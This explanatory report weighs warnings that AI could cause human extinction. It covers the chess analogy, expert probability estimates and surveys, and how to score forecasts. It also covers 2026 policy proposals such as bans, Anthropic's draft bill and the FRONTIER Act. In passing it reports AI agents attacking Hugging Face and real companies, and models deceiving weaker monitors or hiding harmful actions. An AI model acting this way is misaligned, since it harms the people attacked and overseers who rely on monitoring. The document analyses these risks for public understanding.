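When critics ask how a superintelligence would defeat humanity, Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a chess analogy. An amateur playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can't predict its moves. If she could, she would play as well as it does. But she can confidently predict that she will lose. They argue that we can likewise be confident a superintelligence would defeat humanity without knowing how. Their book includes a story about an AI called Sable, which they offer as an illustration rather than a forecast.

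The answer is reasonable up to a point. Nobody could supply the exact plan of a more intelligent opponent, and the opponent might also have rejected any plan that a critic can refute.

However, we can predict the result against Stockfish because it has already beaten people many times, under fixed rules and with equal pieces. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity. Skill also doesn't make up for every disadvantage. Stockfish can't checkmate anyone if it has only a king. An AI system would start without factories, soldiers or a body, although it might obtain money and pay or persuade people to act for it. Chess doesn't show how much intelligence can achieve from such a weak starting position, which is what the disagreement is about.

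The chess answer makes the claim uncheckable if used carelessly. If a biologist shows that one route would leave survivors, the speaker can always say that a superintelligence would find another. An assessor should then ask what limits on a system's resources, if any, would prevent it from winning. If the speaker says none would, they are assuming that the system would win.

The broader principle is partly testable, because it implies that the more capable side will usually win open-ended contests even when it starts at a disadvantage. Researchers can give an AI system few resources and set it against well-equipped human defenders in a closed exercise. They can also measure how often a weaker monitor stops a stronger model that is trying to deceive it. Neither experiment would prove anything about extinction, but repeated easy victories for the humans should make people less confident in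 the chess analogy.

### Observations that would change the assessment

New evidence about automated research and the aims of AI systems should arrive within a year or two. Evidence about the final step will be harder for the public to judge, because biologists can't safely publish a detailed route to mass death. A reporter may have to ask several independent specialists for their judgment without seeing all their reasons.

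| Step | What would strengthen it | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| AI does AI research without people | Models invent training methods as good as new human ones; METR's staff find AI-designed evaluations useful | Scores on judgment tasks stay low through 2027 while coding scores keep rising |
| AI becomes far more capable than people | Each round of improvement takes less time than the last with the same computing power, including on tasks without checkable answers | Rounds take as long as before despite much more AI labour; labs run short of chips for experiments |
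| The aims are not the intended ones | Models in ordinary use hide harmful actions or pursue goals that nobody gave them | Harmful behaviour becomes rare in tests that models can't recognise as tests, and outsiders fail to bring it back |
| People lose control | Staff try to stop a system and need days to succeed; stronger models routinely deceive monitors | Monitors keep catching models more capable than themselves, and independent investigators confirm it |
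| Most or all people die | Independent specialists agree that a route exists which present defences could not stop; AI systems beat strong human defenders from weak starting positions | Specialists find large groups of survivors in every scenario they examine; AI systems keep losing unless people help them |

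## Weighing the probabilities

Someone can find every step of that route plausible and still think the whole of it unlikely, so a stated probability is useful. In his reply to Coxon, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote "I personally think", so the figure is his own degree of belief and not something Anthropic measured or calculated.

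### What kind of number it is

Hubinger weighed the arguments and evidence, presumably including some that outsiders can't see, and chose a number for how strongly he expects AI to cause human extinction. He had no past cases to count, and he published no model. An insurer who gives a driver a 3% chance of an accident next year has counted the accidents of similar drivers. Scientists have never observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but they can use physics to extrapolate from the thousands of smaller impacts they have recorded.

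Someone who gives an event a 10% probability should find it about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of ten. If they give 10% to many unrelated events, about one in ten should happen. Hubinger wrote "greater than" 10%, so his estimate could be 11% or 60%.

He was also talking about systems that don't exist yet. ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays a BBC report, reports that he called the risk from current models "low" and worried that the technology might soon improve itself. Axios compares his figure with Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one in 10 chance of ending in catastrophe. The comparison conveys the stakes, but Boeing's head of safety could base an estimate on crash records and test flights, which have no equivalent for future AI systems.

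The table lists Hubinger's figure alongside other often-quoted figures. The last two come from *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts.

| Person | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | More than 10% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Human extinction in some reports, an AI-driven catastrophe in others | None quoted | 10% to 20% |
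| Elon Musk | Reported only as "the risk" | None quoted | Up to 20% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None quoted | 25% |
| Roman Yampolskiy, computer scientist | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | None quoted | 99% |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Existential catastrophe caused by AI | None quoted | Effectively zero |

Only Hubinger's figure comes with both a clear event and a date.

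### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey avoids some of this by asking many people questions in the same words. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published in six leading AI venues. Its organisers, from AI Impacts, randomly assigned three versions of the extinction question to different respondents.

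| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes that outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause that outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version.

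The answers are logically inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined, yet its median was higher. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. But a change of wording doubled the median, and adding a deadline of 100 years did not lower it.

Other questions in the survey were even more sensitive to wording. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation only by 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the researchers asked. Graduates who first saw example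 odds of other rare events gave far lower estimates.

Nolan noted that Hubinger's figure is close to the survey's median of 10% for losing control, which was also the median in the 2022 round. But the survey question had no deadline. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% over all future time but below 1% in the next decade, and so disagree considerably with Hubinger. The question also counted permanent disempowerment, which people might survive.

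Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. That is normal for a survey of this size, but nobody knows whether worried people were more likely to answer. This kind of selection can change the results a lot. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that organisers asked the audience of an event at Harvard on AI and existential risk nearly the same question, and the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The wording differed slightly and AI had advanced since 2023, but the median was probably so high mainly because people who go to a talk about extinction are unusually worried about it.

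Within the large survey, researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. The 2025 survey of experts found that many of them knew little about the central ideas of AI safety, despite being skilled in machine learning. Studying the problem may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to study it, and these surveys can't distinguish between the two explanations.

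### Specialists against superforecasters

AI researchers know about AI, but they have no special training in prediction. *Superforecasters* are generally not AI experts, but they proved unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within a year or so. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists. Participants made forecasts, explained them, and could earn money by persuading others.

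The median AI specialist gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, point out that the specialists also disagreed widely among themselves, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0.25% to 12%. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument.

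The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk, to find out why. After their discussions, the concerned group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology gives figures of 25% and 0.1%, which appear to date from before the discussions. If so, the concerned group's estimate fell only from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times.

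The project counted a disaster only if it caused extinction or left humanity in a state of collapse for at least a million years, so a takeover that left billions of people alive would not qualify. When the organisers asked instead about the deaths of more than 60% of humans within five years, the medians rose to 32% and 1%. The strict definition therefore explains some of the low figures but very little of the disagreement.

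Much of the disagreement came from people's general views of the world. Someone who thinks that societies nearly always adapt to new technology will want far more evidence before predicting a catastrophe than someone who thinks that a more capable species usually displaces a less capable one. Neither view is about language models, so no benchmark result would settle which is right.

#### The newest panel

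The institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists framing, selection and anchoring (the influence of a number already seen) as weaknesses of expert surveys. The review says a fixed panel addresses some of these weaknesses by tracking how individuals change their minds.

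The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the results of a round held between 19 May and 10 June. Experts estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The paper gives the median expert's answers under two assumptions about progress up to 2030.

| Assumed progress by 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
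|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Human extinction would include the deaths of more than 10% of people. If those deaths came within five years, Hubinger's estimate implies a probability of more than 10% for the panel's event by 2036. The median expert gave it 5% by 2050, even assuming rapid progress. So Hubinger gives at least twice the probability to a far worse outcome, with 14 fewer years for it to happen. He may know something that the panel doesn't, but his estimate is high even among experts. The panel answered before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, which may have changed some minds.

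In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters doubted that AI would kill everyone, but they do expect it to cause serious harm. Their median probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the public.

According to *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its first LEAP report after the blogger titotal explained an error involving a question framed as a prediction about the panel's own views. A summary can easily confuse predictions of what other experts will say with predictions of what will happen.

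### How accurate the two groups have been

Nobody can check the extinction forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both superforecasters and specialists underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

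Over all 38 questions, though, the specialists and the superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The specialists overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture by more than the superforecasters did. Individuals in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute also found no meaningful connection between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk.

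Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI since then. In spring 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3 hours and 6 minutes.

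AI's progress in mathematics was a bigger surprise. The researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind the proof-checking software Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

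An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone wouldn't discredit the panel. But the surprises have mostly been in the same direction, with AI progressing faster than forecast, so an assessor should be suspicious of any low extinction estimate that depends on slow progress. The surprises are much weaker evidence about whether a very capable system would turn on people, or whether it could kill them all, so someone who was wrong about the Olympiad could still be right about both.

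### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They argue that a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that a forecaster has only a few ways to provide one.

One way to estimate the probability of extinction is to count similar events, which forecasters call a *reference class*. Suggested classes include the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't use any of these to work out whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the people AI has killed so far wouldn't help either. The figure would probably be tiny, titotal explains in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, but it would be based on today's technology.

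Scientists can use an accepted model to estimate the probability of an asteroid impact, but there is no such model of how technology, companies and governments will interact over decades.

The remaining evidence is the forecaster's record, but someone with an excellent record could still greatly overestimate the probability of extinction. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet their forecasts differ only on events with a true probability below 1%, and the usual scoring rules penalize those differences only slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that telling the two apart reliably would take around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

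They also suspect that the estimates tend to be too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

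A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, let alone that restrictions would increase the risk, as the essay also claims. And if policies should work when the danger is negligible, they should presumably also work when it is large.

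A related reply is that no government can avoid making an estimate. A government that acts as if the probability were zero has no better reference class for that figure than Hubinger has for 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that those who want to restrict others should carry the burden of proof. That is a respectable political principle for deciding who has to make the case, but it doesn't help us estimate the danger. They trust superforecasters more than AI experts, and the superforecasters' 0.38% is about a one in 260 chance of everyone dying by 2100. They say that even this may be a vast overestimate, which is possible, but they have no way to show it.

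Defenders of forecasting add that people who refuse to use numbers end up using even vaguer words, such as "negligible". Forecasters can also revise a number as the situation changes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance of Russia invading Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still ruling an invasion out. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can give probabilities to one-off events like this, but argue that AI extinction is much further from anything in the past. They also doubt that policymakers all interpret the numbers the same way. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered her own estimate of 15% as a sign of optimism.

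Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the estimates are imprecise. Nobody could defend an estimate of 10% over one of 5%, and a law that depended on the difference would have no basis. But the estimates are still informative. When people who have studied a danger give estimates from 0.1% to 25%, a legislator learns that the danger isn't established and that informed people can't rule it out. What a government should do at a given probability is a separate question.

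Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests a way to report this more honestly. If you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, you know that at least one side has a star, so your *belief* in rolling a star, in Lohn's technical sense, is 1/6. The three unseen sides could also have stars, so its *plausibility* is 4/6. Someone who has to give a single probability might say 1/3, based on the three sides they saw, which would hide how much they don't know.

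An expert who says 25% might have strong evidence that catastrophe is unlikely but possible, or might have almost no evidence and be guessing. Lohn recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Hubinger has not given a number for either, and his answers would probably be more useful than a more precise probability.

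It also helps to ask what a forecaster assumes people will do. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers observed that if we would certainly deflect any dangerous asteroid, the chance of an impact is close to zero, but only because we would act. Hubinger's figure could be the risk if the labs carry on as they are, or the risk after allowing for the chance that governments stop them. A sceptic who gives 1% because they expect the world to respond in time may agree with him about the danger if it doesn't.

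### Multiplying the steps

A forecaster can make an estimate easier to examine by splitting it into steps. The table does this for extinction by 2036, with invented numbers for a sceptic and a worried researcher. It has four steps because it combines the first two steps of the route.

| Step | Sceptic | Worried researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes far more capable than people by 2036 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
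| If so, its aims are not the intended ones | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| If both, people lose control of it | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| If all three, everyone dies by 2036 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| All four | 0.02, or 2% | 0.157, or about 16% |

Neither person's estimate sounds unreasonable at any step, and at no step is one estimate more than twice the other. Yet their totals, roughly 2% and 16%, differ almost eightfold because these moderate differences multiply. People who disagree this way will get further by discussing the steps than by arguing about the totals.

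The multiplication works only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) × P(D given A, B and C)

The third row is easy to fill in wrongly. The sceptic's overall chance of losing control is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. Entering that 10% in the third row instead of 50% would count the doubts about the first two steps twice and reduce the total to 0.4%.

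Davila Montenegro warns that the uncertainties may be linked, which makes simply multiplying guesses misleading. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, the second and third steps each have a 90% chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each step then averages 50%, and multiplying the averages gives 25%. The correct chance of both steps happening is the average of 81% (if alignment is hard) and 1% (if it is easy), which is 41%. Bad aims would be evidence that alignment is hard, so the third step should have a higher probability once the second has happened.

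A chain also covers only one route to extinction, so the chance that a terrorist group kills everyone with an AI-designed virus would have to be added separately. Someone who wants a small answer can get one by splitting the route into 15 steps and giving each a modest-sounding 70%, because multiplied together they come to less than half a percent.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay contest entry, Bates gives a best estimate of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, but argues that averages mislead when the uncertainty about each step is very wide. Suppose there is a 90% chance that we live in a world where the risk is 1%, and a 10% chance that we live in one where it is 51%. The average is 6%, which is not the risk in either world. The average is still the right number to use for a single bet, but it doesn't show that most of the danger comes from the second world, or that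 research to find out which world we are in would be extremely valuable.

### Scoring two people who disagree

The sceptic and the worried researcher can't settle their argument about extinction by waiting for it. They can agree on earlier events that bear on the steps, write down probabilities, and compare the results. The usual measure is the *Brier score*. For each event, take the probability *p* that the person gave and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The score is the average of the squared differences over all *N* events:

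Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ(*p* − *o*)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) describes two qualities that the score rewards. *Calibration* means that things given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. *Resolution* means giving higher probabilities to the things that happen than to those that don't.

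Suppose that the two agree on four events for the end of 2027. The forecasts and outcomes are again invented.

| Event by the end of 2027 | Worried researcher | Sceptic | Happened? | Squared errors (researcher, sceptic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI invents a training method as good as a new human one in an independent test | 0.7 | 0.3 | Yes | 0.09, 0.49 |
| METR's time horizon passes 170 hours | 0.9 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.01, 0.16 |
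| A company confirms that a model in ordinary use hid a seriously harmful action | 0.6 | 0.1 | No | 0.36, 0.01 |
| Stronger models deceive weaker monitors in most trials of an agreed test | 0.5 | 0.2 | No | 0.25, 0.04 |
| Brier score | | | | 0.18, 0.18 |

The totals are practically equal, but the worried researcher was far better on what AI could do and the sceptic on how it would behave. If each adopted the other's numbers where the other did better, both would use 0.8 for the first step, 0.4 for the second and 0.5 for the third. Keeping their own numbers for the last step, they would arrive at 3.2% and 6.4%. Their estimates would then differ twofold instead of almost eightfold, and they would disagree only about how likely a system out of control would be to kill everyone.

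Four events are far too few to justify such a large change, and events that share a cause, such as a general speed-up in AI, provide less evidence than the same number of independent events. No amount of scoring could show the pair whether the probability of the last step should be 20% or 40%. They would also need to agree beforehand on how much each result should change their estimates. Otherwise, whoever scores worse on a question can decide afterwards that it had little to do with extinction.

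## Judging a warning that offers little or no remedy

Someone who has settled on a rough probability still has to decide what to do, and most resignation warnings help little with that. Forlini objected that Coxon left the public with nothing to do. If she is right, his warning is hard to act on, but the danger is no less likely to be real.

### A diagnosis without a cure

In June 1981, doctors in Los Angeles published the first account of AIDS, a report of five cases of a rare pneumonia in previously healthy young men. They had no cure to offer, and the first drug against the virus reached the market only in 1987. But they were right, and their report was useful because it set others looking for the cause. By 1985, blood banks could screen donations for the virus.

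In the case of AI, the lack of a remedy is part of the warning. Hubinger and Marks both say that researchers don't yet know how to align a superintelligence. Coxon assumes this in his thread, so offering a working method there would have contradicted his own argument.

Critics can more fairly ask for a political remedy, such as a law or a treaty, but training models doesn't teach anyone to draft laws, and other people can do that later. Kokotajlo had no detailed plan for slowing AI when he left OpenAI in 2024, but that didn't show whether his fears were justified. The group he now leads, the AI Futures Project, has since published a plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, and tentative proposals for American law, *How to pace the US frontier*.

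### When an action is worth its cost

Whether to act is a different matter, because it depends on the remedy. Let *p* be the probability of the disaster, *L* the loss if it happens, *s* the share of that loss an action would avert, and *C* the cost of the action. On average the action saves *p* × *L* × *s*, so it pays when that is more than *C*, or in other words when

p > C / (L × s)

Suppose a measure costs 1 unit and the disaster would cause a loss of 100 units. If the measure would avert 20% of that loss, it is worthwhile only if the probability of disaster exceeds 1/(100 × 0.2), or 5%. If it would avert only 2%, the threshold is 50%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should support the measure in the first case and oppose it in the second.

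These numbers are invented. Nobody could work out real ones for Coxon's temporary ban, because he described it too vaguely for anyone to estimate its cost or effect. A legislator who agrees with everything he wrote about the danger still can't tell whether the probability is above the threshold.

The rule also shows why people who disagree about how likely extinction is can sometimes agree on what to do. If a measure costs 0.01 units and averts 10% of the loss, its threshold is 0.1%. Even the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is above that, so they should support the measure.

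The calculation leaves out who would bear the burden of the action, which matters a good deal in politics. It also holds only if the action helps. If a ban in one country gave the lead to a less careful developer in another, *s* would be negative, and the ban would not be justified however likely disaster was.

### The remedies proposed in 2026

The table lists the main proposals. It includes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, because critics measure Anthropic's draft bill against it.

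| Proposal | What it would change | A sign that it was working | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon's temporary ban | Labs would stop improving what their models can do | New models stop beating old ones in independent tests, while alignment methods get better | An idea in a post; the Sanders bill comes closest |
| Amodei's pacing plan | Evaluators would work inside every lab; labs and then governments would agree limits on speed | Evaluators confirm that labs held models back when safety work was behind | Anthropic follows parts of it voluntarily |
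| Sanders and Casar's bill | A permanent ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced AI development until a new agency has set rules | Inspectors find no forbidden training run, in America or abroad | Unveiled 23 September |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluators would check models; the Commerce Department could ask a court to block one | The department wins an order before a dangerous model does harm | Leaked 16 October; Anthropic promised to revise part of it |
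| FRONTIER Act | The largest developers would face audits and have to report incidents and assess catastrophic risks | Auditors find faults, and labs fix them before release | Introduced in the House on 23 July |
| Robinson's safety culture | Labs would build in backup safeguards, as nuclear plants and airports do | Serious incidents become rarer as use grows | A proposal in an essay |
| Tighter security | Labs would isolate agents better and limit what they can reach | Agents and hired attackers fail to break out of test environments | More than 100 organisations have signed a letter on cyberdefence |
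| Resilience | Hospitals, banks and governments could keep working through an attack | They recover faster in drills | A proposal in an essay |

No entry in the third column is direct evidence about extinction. If humanity is still here in 2036, supporters of a ban will say it worked and opponents will say the danger was never real. An assessor can only check whether a measure changed its intended target, and then judge how much that target matters.

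### Why people with the same fear disagree

Amodei agrees with Coxon about most of the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worries that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

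His main reason is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He and Coxon could agree on the probability and the loss and still disagree about *s*. Suppose two people both put the risk at 25% and agree that a ban would cost 2 units against a loss of 100. The first expects other countries to join, so that the ban averts 20% of the loss, which makes her threshold 10%. The second expects China to carry on, so that the ban averts only 2%, which makes his threshold 100%. The first should support the ban and the second should oppose it. They should argue about what China would do rather than about p(doom), on which they already agree.

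Amodei also believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He doesn't say what evidence would change the company's mind, so the promise offers little reassurance.

The value of a slowdown also depends on how the extra time is used. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones they had then. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can deceive people and attack computers, he thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. People who call for a pause often don't explain what the time would be for, and his explanation is a good one. But his remedy depends on the research succeeding, and Christiano doubts that current approaches will.

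The *Bloomberg* columnist Parmy Olson thinks Amodei's remedy is far too mild for the danger he describes. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, Olson (2026) argues that if he really agreed with Coxon, he would halt his company's most advanced research, especially on agents that can build their own successors. She also thinks a halt would cost less than investors fear, because much of AI's future value will come from using existing models. If she is right, *C* is smaller than Amodei assumes and the threshold for a ban is lower.

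Olson's precedent is the voluntary moratorium on certain gene-splicing experiments that leading biologists called for in 1974. It is encouraging, but it covered a small field with little money at stake. In February 1975 the biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety precautions matched to the danger of each experiment. By contrast, Coxon's ban has no condition for ending it, so it is hard to estimate how much would be lost under it.

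#### Who decides

Some of the disagreement is more about who should set the pace of AI than about how fast it should go. Coxon, as quoted by paddo, wrote that the endgame should not start from "a private company's Slack", whereas Amodei's September plan began with Anthropic setting its own rules and inviting evaluators to watch. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomes the idea of a slowdown and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

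Amodei moved towards this view in November. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as saying that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution", because a single company that defects could endanger the public. He now wants the law to require risk assessments, government-approved testing and evaluators inside every lab. He also wants a "speed limit" on self-improvement and a way to moderate the pace of the whole industry.

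Anthropic has started to apply some of this to itself. It waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving later models, and it has postponed training its next model from November to January. The company says no incident prompted the delay, which was meant to give staff time to improve security and alignment. Delaying a model, like OpenAI's decision to cancel one, is better evidence of caution than publishing an essay.

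The 14-day wait is a smaller concession, since time horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks at the rate METR measured. But the wait could be useful if staff spend it on tests that might lead them to keep the model away from research altogether. A reporter should ask what happens during the 14 days and whether any model has failed those tests.

### The bills and their prospects

Sanders's bill is the strictest proposal. His office announced it on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Anyone who breaks its ban on artificial superintelligence could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several current employees of AI companies support the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, considers an existential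 catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course. Scholz and Amodei both work at frontier labs and fear losing control of AI, but they want nearly opposite laws.

The bill's definition of superintelligence needs work. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people in the field would call that AGI, and a prosecutor might argue that today's best models already qualify. The summary also includes systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That is much closer to what Coxon fears, but a developer might discover only after building a system that it had this ability. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes that people could still destroy one.

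Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one at all. Hashim adds that the court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of not blocking it.

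Evaluators would also certify themselves, and the labs could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects evaluators to compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft does require them to report an imminent danger within 72 hours, and Hashim thinks it handles company security and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act does. An Anthropic spokesperson told *Politico* that the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

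Most of these critics share Anthropic's fears about AI but disagree with the company about whom to trust. Hashim quotes Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic fears a government that enforces rules against Anthropic more than one too weak to enforce rules against everybody. The company has some reason for this fear, since the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw its two best models in June. But a law written to restrain a hostile administration would also restrain a careful one.

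After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. Amodei's November principles go well beyond that. Under them, the government would license evaluators and could use an administrative process to block training inside a lab as well as a model's release. On all these points, the principles are closer to the critics' views than to the October draft. But these are only principles, so an aide should wait for the text of a bill before concluding that the company has changed its position.

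The FRONTIER Act is the most conventional of the three. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that grow with the size of the developer. The bill had five original cosponsors from both parties.

On 30 November, Stanton still described US AI legislation as largely stalled. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then would have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers and have called AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may be willing to cooperate after the midterms.

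### Remedies that don't depend on extinction

The last three proposals in the table would be useful even if nobody had predicted extinction. Agents have already broken into real companies, so better security is worthwhile at almost any estimate of the larger risk. Hall reports that HackerOne, Trail of Bits and Anthropic signed the cyberdefence letter that OpenAI released in August, so people who disagree about superintelligence can evidently agree on the need for better security.

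The backup systems that Robinson wants are attractive because two safeguards can both fail far less often than either fails alone. If each fails once in 100 attacks, and their failures are unrelated, both fail once in 10,000. If the second fails in half the cases that defeat the first, both fail once in 200, which is fifty times as often.

For AI, the less favourable figure may be more realistic, because the reasoning that misled Mythos 5 would also have misled one of Anthropic's monitors. A second safeguard that relies on the same reasoning adds little, so a lab that claims several layers of protection should show that they fail for different reasons. Aviation and nuclear power also became safe partly because people studied accidents. Nobody would be left to study an extinction, so Robinson's remedy is much better suited to the attacks on hospitals that he describes.

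In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence. They consider AI transformative and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They expect people and organisations to change slowly, which would limit how quickly AI can affect the world and give institutions time to prepare.

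Resilience helps whatever the cause of the harm. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is safer from human criminals, rogue agents and faulty software updates. But resilience offers much less protection against an adversary that keeps looking for new ways to attack, so someone who accepts Christiano's account of superintelligence will think it worthwhile but far from enough. Bengio's call for safety researchers to leave the labs could be seen the same way, and only a few hundred people can act on it.

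### The cost of false alarms

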